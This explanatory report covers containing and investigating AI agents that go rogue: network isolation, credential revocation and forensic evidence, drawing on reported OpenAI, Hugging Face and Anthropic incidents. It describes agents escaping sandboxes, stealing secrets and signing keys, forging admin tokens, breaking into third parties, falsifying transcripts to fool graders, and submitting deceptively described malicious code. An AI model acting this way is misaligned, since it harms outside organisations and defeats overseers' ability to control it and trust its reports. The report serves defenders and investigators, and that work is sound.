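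Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. In an experiment that supports this, researchers replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run and counted how often the model went on to interact with the real company's site. It did so about 69% of the time in the original version and 67% when they added a record showing that the company was years old. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

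An incident team can repeat Anthropic's mistake by ordering isolation and assuming that the order worked. The team needs to test the isolation from inside the machine by trying to reach an outside address, both directly and through every service that is still available, and by confirming that the monitor and stop command respond. The suspect agent should not be running during these checks.

Anthropic recommends verifying the network settings before every evaluation. It also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Responders will rarely have time for these checks during an incident, so they would have to do them in advance.

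Passing such a test once is not enough. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package server failed, but about 35 hours later agents were on the internet again.

### When an agent loses access

OpenAI found that the models in the July incident had increasingly learned during training to probe and exploit their environments, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working properly. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and the training process rewarded it for doing so.

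Isolation also cuts off an agent's tools and internet access, so some agents may look for another route. This is an inference from OpenAI's study of training tasks, which did not test what agents do when responders disconnect them during a job.

Anthropic's January incident is the closest real example. The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The agent recognised the problem and tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in the test software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target, explored its surroundings, found the open route to the internet and broke into a third party's system. If the abort command had worked, the break-in would probably not have happened.

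Models react very differently. Anthropic later gave eight of them simulated coding and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed these tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, the range suggests that a team needs to know how its own model behaves.

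Refusing one action at a time can also lead an agent to try alternatives. Anthropic tested how the incidents would have gone under "auto mode", a feature of its coding product that refuses dangerous actions, gives the reason and lets the agent continue. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal with a similar action, which auto mode also refused. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal.

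The disk-wiping program in NIST's 2012 warning reacts to disconnection in a way its author chose in advance, and it damages the disconnected machine. An agent's reaction depends on the model and the task. It may wait, give up or search for another route, and any harm may fall on somebody else's systems. In either case, responders cannot assume that cutting the connection ended the danger.

That doesn't justify leaving a suspect machine connected. NIST also calls delayed containment dangerous, because an attacker can use the time to gain more access. An agent looking for a way out of a properly isolated machine is much less dangerous than one that already has internet access. Responders should pause the agent first if they can do it quickly. Otherwise they should cut off the shared services at the same time as everything else.

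### Models that run somewhere else

Isolating a machine does not stop a model that runs on a different one. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers that execute the actions a model requests. In the retailer example, the model runs at an outside provider, and cutting the private line keeps it from acting through the retailer's host. This is enough because the software that runs the agent's loop is on the same host.

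Suppose the provider also ran the loop, because the retailer had rented a complete agent that worked on the provider's machines and logged in to the ticket system over the internet. Isolating an employee's computer would not stop that agent. The retailer would have to block its access to the ticket system, cancel its login or ask the provider to stop it. The victim of a break-in may not know which provider to ask, as Hugging Face found in July.

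The word "isolated" can mislead responders because an isolated agent may still be running. Anthropic recommends that a test environment have no outside connection except to the model itself, with the keys for that connection kept elsewhere. An agent in such an environment has no internet access but can keep working indefinitely, so responders who find it there still have to stop it.

OpenAI handled the network and the models separately. It restricted network access on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic.

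### OpenAI's network changes

On 20 July OpenAI initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment where the agents had run. It greatly reduced the workloads' connections to the web cache and deleted the private links to the cache. It also blocked access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. Two weeks earlier OpenAI had repaired the server and let agents use it again.

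OpenAI also required every workload to run inside a small virtual machine. It added controls to prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines. Agents had used stolen credentials to create some the day before, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

The design OpenAI described in August gives high-risk workloads two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines on which the sandboxes run. An agent that escapes its sandbox still has to get past the cluster's controls. OpenAI prohibits these workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service, except for a cached service that specific tasks may need. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services they can reach.

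Two layers would not have been enough in July if both had allowed traffic to the package server. The ban on indirect access addresses that problem more directly. But the cached service is still an exception, and agents had used the earlier web cache as a route out in May.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. This is a strong argument for also changing what agents are inclined to do, but a weaker one against working on isolation, since checking the network beforehand might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

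Attackers can also use stolen credentials to get past a network boundary. During the July attack, agents stole a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network, which gives approved machines access to the company's internal systems. They used it to enrol a machine they controlled at another cloud company, then downloaded code that Hugging Face's network controls would otherwise have protected.

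## Revoking and rotating credentials

Blocking a machine's connections doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen password elsewhere, so responders also revoke credentials, which makes them invalid, and rotate them, which replaces them with new ones. This locks out an intruder who can't obtain the replacements. An AI agent can often obtain them because it needs to collect passwords and renew logins to do its job.

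### Credentials an agent may hold

The simplest credential is a fixed key, such as a password, which works until someone cancels it. Companies often keep many of these keys in one place. During the July attack, agents read 136 keys from a single secrets store at Hugging Face, according to Tailscale (2026), which makes the private-network software that Hugging Face used. One was a reusable key for adding test machines to the company's network. Agents used it to add 181 machines over several days. Each machine received its own identity, so cancelling the key would have blocked new machines but not removed those already on the network.

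The retailer's support agent holds a fixed key for the ticket database, along with a short-lived access token and the refresh token that renews it.

An agent may also hold permissions that a person has delegated to it. An employee who lets an agent answer email gives it a grant, a standing consent to act in the employee's name, and the identity service issues tokens based on that grant. The logs may then show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. Changing the employee's password may not cancel the grant, so responders have to revoke it separately.

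With a machine identity, the cloud provider vouches for a computer, and programs running on it can request short-lived tokens without storing any secret. Tailscale recommends this over its own reusable keys because it leaves no stored secret for a thief to copy. This protects well against outsiders but much less against an agent running on the machine, since the agent may be one of the programs entitled to request a token.

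### Why a revoked token can keep working

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, describes two designs for access tokens. In one, the token is only a reference, which the receiving service looks up with the issuer every time, so a revocation takes effect at the next lookup.

In the other design, the token is self-contained. It carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, and the receiving service checks all of these without contacting the issuer. This saves a lookup and works when the issuer is offline. However, the signature proves who issued the token and that nobody altered it, but doesn't show whether the account is still active, so the service will accept the token until it expires, even if the issuer has disabled the account (API Evangelist, 2026). To refuse it sooner, the service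 needs newer information than the token contains, such as a list of blocked accounts.

Revoking one token may also leave a related one working. The standard requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. It lets each issuer decide whether revoking an access token also revokes the refresh token behind it. If the issuer runs several servers, a revocation may reach some later than others, which Lodderstedt and colleagues call a propagation delay.

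An agent can therefore keep its access for at most *d* + *r* after revocation, where *d* is the propagation delay and *r* is the time left on the agent's newest access token when that delay ends.

Suppose that a revocation takes five minutes to reach all of the retailer's identity servers, and that the team revokes the support agent's refresh token at 14:00. The agent's current access token dates from 13:40, so it works until 14:40 and the software can't renew it. If the access token expired at 14:04 instead, the software could renew it through a server that had not yet received the revocation, and the agent would keep its access until 15:04.

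| Arrangement | Delay (*d*) | Most life left (*r*) | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tokens, valid for one hour | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Self-contained tokens, valid for five minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tokens looked up with the issuer every time | 5 minutes | Irrelevant | 5 minutes |
| Any token, if the agent can fetch or make new credentials | 5 minutes | Renewable | No limit |

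Shorter-lived tokens can make an agent harder to stop, because its software needs a valid token to check for a stop command. If the team has cut the host off from the identity service, the software cannot renew its token, so a five-minute token leaves at most five minutes to stop the agent. Looking up every token with the issuer has a similar drawback, because a stop service that cannot reach the issuer cannot accept anyone's token. The retailer could avoid both problems by letting the software check for a stop command without logging in. Sending the command would still require a login, but letting a program read it without one does little harm.

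The table's last row is the dangerous one. Suppose the team changes the database password at 14:10, and a rotation program puts the new one in the secrets store, as it does every month. At 14:11 the database rejects the agent's old password. The retailer's programmers expected passwords to change, so they wrote the agent's software to check the secrets store again whenever a password is rejected. The agent's access token is valid until 14:40, so at 14:12 it collects the new password, which has no expiry date.

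At 14:40 the agent can no longer reach the secrets store, the package server or the stop service, so it stops receiving stop commands. The team has replaced the password, but the agent has the new one and can keep reading orders and issuing refunds unless its software halts when it cannot check for a stop command.

Waiting until 15:05 to change the password would prevent this, but the old password would stay valid for another hour. A better option is to add a rule at the secrets store that refuses all requests from this agent, whatever token it presents, because the rule takes effect immediately. The team should also close the agent's open database connections. Many databases check a password only when a connection begins, so an open connection can keep working after the password changes.

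### Accounts that several programs share

If the team cancels the account that the support agent shares with the monitor, the agent can no longer write to the feed and the monitor can no longer read it. The agent can work without the feed, so it may keep running, and staff can't see what it does with its other credentials.

A shared account also makes actions hard to attribute, because the logs show the same name for every user. OpenAI's research workloads had this problem with their shared login for the package server.

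After OpenAI withdrew that login in early July, the agents' next message board used a part of the server that required no login, as Willison notes in the timeline. On 9 July agents also obtained anonymous tokens from the server that were valid for a year, but failed to turn them into administrator access. A service that accepted such a token without checking with the issuer could keep accepting it until July 2027, because that limit depends on the token's expiry time, a setting few people look at.

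Removing a shared login therefore fixes only part of the problem. The server also has to reject connections made without a login, and each run needs its own login so that responders can cancel that run's access and see from the logs what it did. With tens of thousands of agents, a program would have to issue those logins automatically. Responders would then have to protect that program too, because it can create new credentials.

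### Replacements within an intruder's reach

Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered two linked attacks in early 2026. The Trivy team disclosed the first on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that the rotation was incomplete and that the intruder kept some access through credentials that still worked. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634* adds that the team rotated the credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once, and that the attacker could have used a still-valid token during that time to take the new secrets.

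On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of a companion tool's 77 version labels to credential-stealing software, so anyone who relied on those labels might run it. Trivy's team contained the attack in about three hours.

Nobody has established that the attacker took the new secrets as they appeared, but the possibility is enough to make slow rotation a bad idea. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises responders to revoke all credentials at the same time, before issuing any replacements. Everything that depends on those credentials, possibly including the monitor, then stops working until the replacements are in place.

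Replacing all the credentials at once is not enough if the agent can read the new ones where they are stored. The retailer's rotation program worked correctly, and the agent had the new password two minutes later. An agent that maintains a company's servers may have even more direct access to new credentials, because its work can include running the rotation program.

Staff can avoid this by never giving the agent the password. The agent instead sends its request to a proxy, a program between it and the database, and the proxy adds the password and passes the request on. Staff can then rotate the password without giving the agent the new one, and can cut the agent off at the proxy. Tailscale sells a product of this kind and says most of its customers have not looked at it yet. The agent can still misuse any access the proxy permits. The proxy also becomes a shared service worth attacking,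 as OpenAI's package server was.

### Revocation as a warning

An intruder can tell when a stolen credential stops working. A person might then hurry, hide or switch to a login that the responders haven't found. Some malware destroys data instead. Akamai, an internet security company, describes a worm from May 2026 that left a program running on each victim's machine with a stolen token. If the victim revoked the token, the program immediately erased the victim's home directory. SANS Internet Storm Center says that malware with a similar switch "punishes remediation".

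When a machine is infected in this way, responders should pause it or shut it down before revoking the stolen token, so that the program can't react to the revocation. The usual advice to revoke a stolen token as soon as possible is wrong in this case. The token remains valid for a few more minutes, but that is usually less harmful than losing the files.

An agent receives the warning as text in its record. It may report the error and stop, or it may try another credential. In July the agents had other credentials to try, because they posted them to their message board for others to use.

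Rotation can also disable decoy credentials. A security team plants these where an intruder might look. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one raises an alert. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", a category that includes decoys, to its research systems. If the retailer's rotation program replaces every entry in the secrets store, it may overwrite a decoy with a password that triggers no alert.

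Leaving the decoys unchanged would also be a mistake, because anyone who copied the store before the rotation could recognise them as the only entries that stayed the same. The team should replace them with new decoys in the same round, working from a list that it keeps outside the store.

### The signing key and the 956 secrets

On 5 July OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials. The next day it brought online a package server that blocked the functions the agents had used to gain administrator access.

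On 13 July, agents took over the new server through a different flaw and copied its signing key. They used the key to make an administrator token, which the server accepted. Within half an hour, they had used the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

Revoking individual tokens or giving them short expiry times doesn't stop someone with the signing key, who can make new ones. At Hugging Face, the agents found a signing key among the secrets of a group of servers. After that they no longer needed to steal tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 12 July they used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

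The remedy is to replace the signing key, but OpenAI did not yet know that its key had been compromised. Six days later the key was still valid. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different internal model found material left from the earlier attack in a part of the package server that anyone could read without logging in. It included the encrypted signing key, the means of decrypting it and code for making tokens. The agents made a new administrator token and regained control of the server.

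The new agents did not have to steal the key again. OpenAI says they ran on a model from the same family as Astra, its next model at the time, but with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have kept the new ones from getting access, because any agent that found the files gained it. Deleting the files would not have been a simple solution either, because they were also evidence of the theft.

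By 14:43 UTC the same day, agents had read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI kept them. These included master keys for the package server and credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. That tool had raised the alert about unusual activity at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

OpenAI does not report that agents used the sensor credentials. Depending on the tool, an intruder with those credentials could send false readings or interfere with the sensors. Because of that risk, responders have to replace the credentials in the middle of the incident, while they are relying on the sensors.

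Agents had also stolen tokens for the platform that automatically builds and tests software for that research environment. Many companies distribute new passwords through such platforms. If a team did so before shutting the agents out, the agents could get the new passwords too.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. As long as the server accepted the stolen key, agents could have made a new administrator token after every deletion. OpenAI cut off the agents' route to the server that day by blocking the research workloads' access to it.

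METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, so this part relies only on OpenAI's account.

### How two replaced credentials connected the investigations

A credential remains useful as evidence after it stops working. OpenAI and Hugging Face began to connect their investigations on 20 July, when Hugging Face replied to OpenAI's warning and said it had already replaced two of the credentials.

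Hugging Face could give that answer because it knew which credentials the intruder had taken. It had revoked and rotated those, and begun what it called "a broader precautionary rotation of secrets". If it had replaced everything without recording the reason for each replacement, it would have known only that two of the credentials were out of date, which might have been true of any password that had since been changed.

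The agents had compressed and scrambled their traffic, which made it hard to find out what the intruder had taken. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. A company that replaced only the secrets found in the first scan would have left three-quarters of the exposed secrets in use.

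This is a strong argument for rotating credentials widely, provided that the team keeps a separate record of those it knows an intruder took. The record should give the time and reason for each replacement, but it need not contain the secrets. For long, random keys, the team can store a fingerprint, a short value calculated from the key, from which the key cannot practically be recovered. Two companies can then compare fingerprints without sending each other live credentials.

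Such a comparison would not have helped on 17 July, because OpenAI's responders had not yet found the stolen credentials.

### An order for revocation

After pausing the suspect run, responders should begin with whatever can produce new credentials, including signing keys, refresh tokens, grants, machine identities, rotation programs and any administrator accounts the agent may have created. They should also block the agent's access to the secrets store. Any password they change before doing all this may need changing again.

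Once the team replaces a signing key and services stop accepting the old one, every token signed with the old key stops working, including forged tokens and unexpired ones, so *r* no longer matters in the bound. But this also logs out everyone else who uses the identity service, so the retailer would not want to do it for every odd request. Its agent opened entries in the secrets store that it had never needed, so the team should check at once whether the agent could have reached the signing key.

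Responders next turn to live sessions, meaning access tokens that still work and connections that are already open. The 2013 standard mainly lets a program cancel its own tokens, for example when a user logs out. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security team's incident-management tool could send to an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. That would suit an agent working under an employee's name, because the employee would have to log in before the agent could resume. A service that never checks with the issuer would still accept an unexpired token, so responders would have to block the agent there directly.

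Responders should replace individual passwords and keys last, when the agent can no longer fetch the new ones. They can then follow Docker's advice to revoke all the old credentials before issuing replacements. They should replace every secret the agent could read, including any it didn't use. For the agents that broke into OpenAI's secrets service, that would mean replacing all 956 secrets.

The team should depart from this order only if an outsider is using a particular password to do damage now. In that case, it should cancel the password immediately, unless it suspects malware that reacts to revocation. It can then work through the order from the beginning and change the password again if the agent could have read the replacement.

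The monitor needs its own account before an incident starts. At the retailer, the agent's account should only be able to write to the feed, and the monitor should read the feed through a separate account. The team can then cancel the agent's account without cutting off the monitor's access. The monitor should also raise an alert when the feed stops updating, since an agent that has stopped writing may still be running.

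The monitor needs its own token issuer and its own secrets store, as well as a separate account. If it gets its tokens from the same identity service as the agent, replacing the signing key logs out both. If its password is in the same secrets store as the agent's, an agent that breaks into the store gets the monitor's password too, as happened with OpenAI's sensors.

If the monitor's credentials leak anyway, responders should issue new ones before revoking the old ones. This reverses Docker's order and gives an intruder a few more minutes to use the old credentials, but the team can watch what the intruder does with them.

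## Preserving evidence

Forensic preservation means keeping the data from an incident complete and unaltered so that investigators can establish the cause. Isolating a machine and replacing its passwords both change the systems that investigators will later examine. Investigators mainly want memory, disks and logs after an ordinary breach. If the incident involved an AI agent, they also need a record of what the agent read and what it wrote while deciding what to do, some of which may exist only while the agent is running.

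### Standard forensic practice

Responders collect the most short-lived data first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet best-practice document also known as RFC 3227, ranks sources by how quickly their data disappears. The contents of the processor come first, followed by the machine's memory, list of running programs and network tables, then temporary files and the disk. Backups and logs on other machines can wait because they will probably last longer. Brezinski and Killalea tell responders to finish collecting before they shut a machine down, and to leave the analysis for later.

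NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86; Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) covers how to handle data after it is collected. Investigators make a copy, examine only the copy and keep the original somewhere secure. They calculate a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. They also keep a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who has held the evidence, what each person did with it and when.

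Matching hashes show that the data hasn't changed since it was first hashed, but not that it was accurate then. This is a bigger concern when the AI agent under investigation wrote some of the data.

### What an agent adds

The retailer's team would want several things that an ordinary forensic checklist leaves out, including the agent's working context, which is the text that the software sends the model at each step.

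| Evidence | Where the retailer would look | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Memory of the agent's software | The software stops, or shortens the record to save space |
| Tool calls and their results | The agent's record, the monitor's feed, the database's own log | The sandbox resets, or old logs expire |
| Written reasoning | The provider's replies, if they include it in full | The software discards it after each step |
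| Memory from earlier tasks | A separate store, if the agent has one | The agent overwrites it during the next task |
| Prompts | The software's configuration and the ticket | Staff edit them while fixing the problem |
| Exact model version and settings | The requests to the provider | The provider updates or withdraws the model |

The team needs every request, in order, not just the last working context. When a record grows too long, many agents replace the older parts with a summary, which may leave out the planted ticket that started the incident.

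An agent's settings can contribute to an incident. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the July message board when it had allowed them more reasoning on a task. An investigator who knew the model and the prompt but not the reasoning allowance would have missed this factor.

An agent's written reasoning can change the explanation of an incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, in which the company concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face inferred this mostly from the agents' actions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Either motive could explain a search through Hugging Face's private test data, but preventing a repeat would require different measures for each.

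### Why a rerun may differ

Investigators who give an agent the same prompt again may not see the same behaviour. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Operators can often turn this randomness off, but tiny differences in how computers round numbers can still change the choice when two options are almost equally likely.

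Small differences accumulate over a long run. If a model had a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of following the same path through 200 steps would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The agent's environment also changes. An agent that found other agents' messages on OpenAI's package server in July would not find them after OpenAI removed the server. The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name.

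The same behaviour may still turn up by another path, so investigators can run the task many times and count how often it does. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of fifty, a team that runs the task twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). It would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

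A better method is to load the saved record up to the step before the suspicious action and repeatedly let the model continue from there. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 to test which warnings would have kept the model away from a real company's site. The method requires the exact record and the exact model.

METR could not use the model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and METR reports that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was sensible containment, and OpenAI kept the model in storage, so someone can still study it. But supervised access to a copy on an isolated machine would have allowed some useful experiments, such as checking whether agents still went after other companies' systems when they had no message board.

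### Stopping an agent without losing its record

Brezinski and Killalea advise collecting evidence before shutting a system down, which is risky when an agent is still active. The July agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters overnight, so a team that spent an afternoon watching them would have learned a great deal but exposed Hugging Face to more harm.

Killing the agent's software is quick, but it erases any data the software held only in memory. The retailer might never learn which ticket the agent was reading when it opened the secrets store.

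Pausing is usually the best compromise. Most virtual machine systems let an operator freeze a machine and save its memory and disk together as a snapshot. The agent takes no further steps, and investigators can see what it was working on. Freezing one machine doesn't stop programs the agent has started elsewhere, so responders have to find those separately. If the provider runs the agent's loop, the retailer's snapshot won't contain the working context, so the provider has to save it.

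If a separate system has recorded every step from the start, stopping an agent loses one step at most, which makes the decision to stop it much easier. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that wrote its guidance with help from Hugging Face's responders, tells security leaders to confirm within a week that they are capturing all of their agents' activity. It also recommends setting rules on how long to keep these records. This matters for privacy because a complete record of a support agent contains every customer message it has read.

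Many of the OpenAI transcripts that METR received were missing small pieces, partly because of container resets. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. Asking an agent what it did before a reset would therefore be a poor way to fill the gaps.

### Copies that can run again

Anyone who starts a snapshot of an agent gets a working copy of it, with its unfinished task and any credentials that still work. If an investigator opens the retailer's snapshot on a connected machine, the agent may resume issuing refunds. Investigators should open it only on an isolated machine, and the team should first replace the credentials it contains.

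An agent can restart without anyone intending it, because many companies use software that restarts any program that stops, sometimes from its last saved state. Responders need to switch off automatic restarts for the agent before they pause it.

Files that an agent leaves behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found the package server's signing key in such files. Leaving evidence in place is a mistake if other agents can reach it. The team should copy the files to storage that agents cannot access, check that the hashes match, and then delete the originals.

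OpenAI similarly preserved the files that agents had stored in an outside account and removed the public copies. The preserved files included the credentials that connected its investigation with Hugging Face's, and OpenAI would have lost that lead if it had deleted everything.

OpenAI had also preserved the package server's storage on 5 July, before rebuilding the server. The rebuild had the "side effect of clearing the message board", according to OpenAI, which helped containment because agents could no longer read the old messages there. The preserved copy could have prevented what followed only if someone had studied it before testing resumed two days later.

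### Records the agent could alter

The July agents had a motive to falsify their records because they believed the test's scorer would read them. METR found that at least 96 transcripts (7%) were falsified in places, and all the cases it noticed were easy to spot. It expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some cases that it later found by other means, and more elaborate falsification might have been harder to detect.

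OpenAI stated in its technical report, published the same day, that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account. METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and guessed that a scorer would have used the same kind of transcript. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different log, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed the log itself, even where the log accurately recorded a false result. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it, so the difference remains unexplained.

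METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders and showed little sign of trying to fool people. METR also found that the agents did not seem to be trying to manipulate their written reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. This makes the reasoning unusually good evidence in the July case. A developer that rewarded its models for innocent-looking reasoning might have much weaker evidence.

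The agent's software writes the monitor's feed, so the feed could be wrong. The retailer can check it against the provider's record of what the model asked for and the database's log of the refunds actually issued. If the feed lists ten refunds and the database shows fourteen, the team knows the feed is incomplete. This works only if the agent's credentials don't let it edit those other logs.

Copying evidence early also helps. OpenAI copied the July message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running the package server. By then, the agents could have deleted or edited messages. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out. Hourly copies in storage that the agents could not reach would have shown whether they had changed anything.

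### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

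The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits, METR had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sort of search can miss agents that mainly organised others. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. It usually referred to one of the board's main coordinators.

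METR tested how complete the new set of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. It estimates that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that those transcripts captured a little over 90% of all activity on the board. The transcripts did not include the times of individual actions, so METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

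This much text is cheap to store but slow to read. METR describes many of the transcripts as millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word). If the transcripts averaged four million words, they would all fit on a phone, but one person reading full-time would need more than 170 years to read them.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so people could check only some of it.

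The analysis agents also judged the behavior they reviewed too leniently. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not clearly report that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

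GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. METR also worried that reading transcripts full of cooperating agents could make the model more inclined to side with them. Having a different developer's model repeat part of the work would reduce this risk, although two models can share a blind spot. METR considers that it could not have done an investigation of this size in the time available without AI, and a calculation of the reading time supports this.

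OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the May message boards, the later break-in at OpenAI, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the text. Some critics argue against calling such an investigation independent, particularly when future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

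METR took no payment apart from the credits. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and reports that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to those conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data when it pointed out gaps.

The criticism of METR's scope is better founded than any suggestion that METR wrote what OpenAI wanted to hear, since its findings on falsified transcripts were awkward for OpenAI. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within the period METR reviewed but outside the questions it examined, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt.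 METR describes the instructions, which told agents to use only the assigned weakness, but outsiders would need the exact wording to rerun the test.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to investigate without OpenAI's transcripts. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox they were using as a base. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, it recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. The agents had written to that sandbox, so its logs were weak evidence on their own. Hugging Face strengthened them by matching the logged actions with records from its own platform.

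Fortune reports that most of the actions had failed, so an investigator who counted every attempted theft as a theft would have greatly overstated the damage. Hugging Face remarked that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The evidence was also of poor quality. Rob T. Lee, who helped to write the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance, writes on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that it was full of agents' monologues. It also contained test code that looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee expects investigators to find more of what he calls hallucinated artifacts, which are traces of things an agent made up.

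### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis involved sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and used it on its own servers. Hugging Face then analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, and estimates that the work would usually have taken days.

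*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who objects to tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident or getting a defender's account flagged. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform.

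Delangue's company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But the investigators from METR and Redwood ran into the same safeguards inside OpenAI when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters, and METR calls this crucial to its work.

Sacks's conclusion goes too far. An attacker who wants to improve a piece of malicious code can send the same request as a defender who wants to understand it, and Hugging Face itself said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures. A provider can exempt people it has already checked, but this is little help to a company that has to apply for an exemption during a break-in.

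OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models more freely for security work. When the reporters Soni and Singh asked whether safeguards were hindering such work, OpenAI pointed them to its blog post announcing Hugging Face's access, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Hugging Face had already published its account of the intrusion by the time it got access, so the access could help only with the rest of the investigation.

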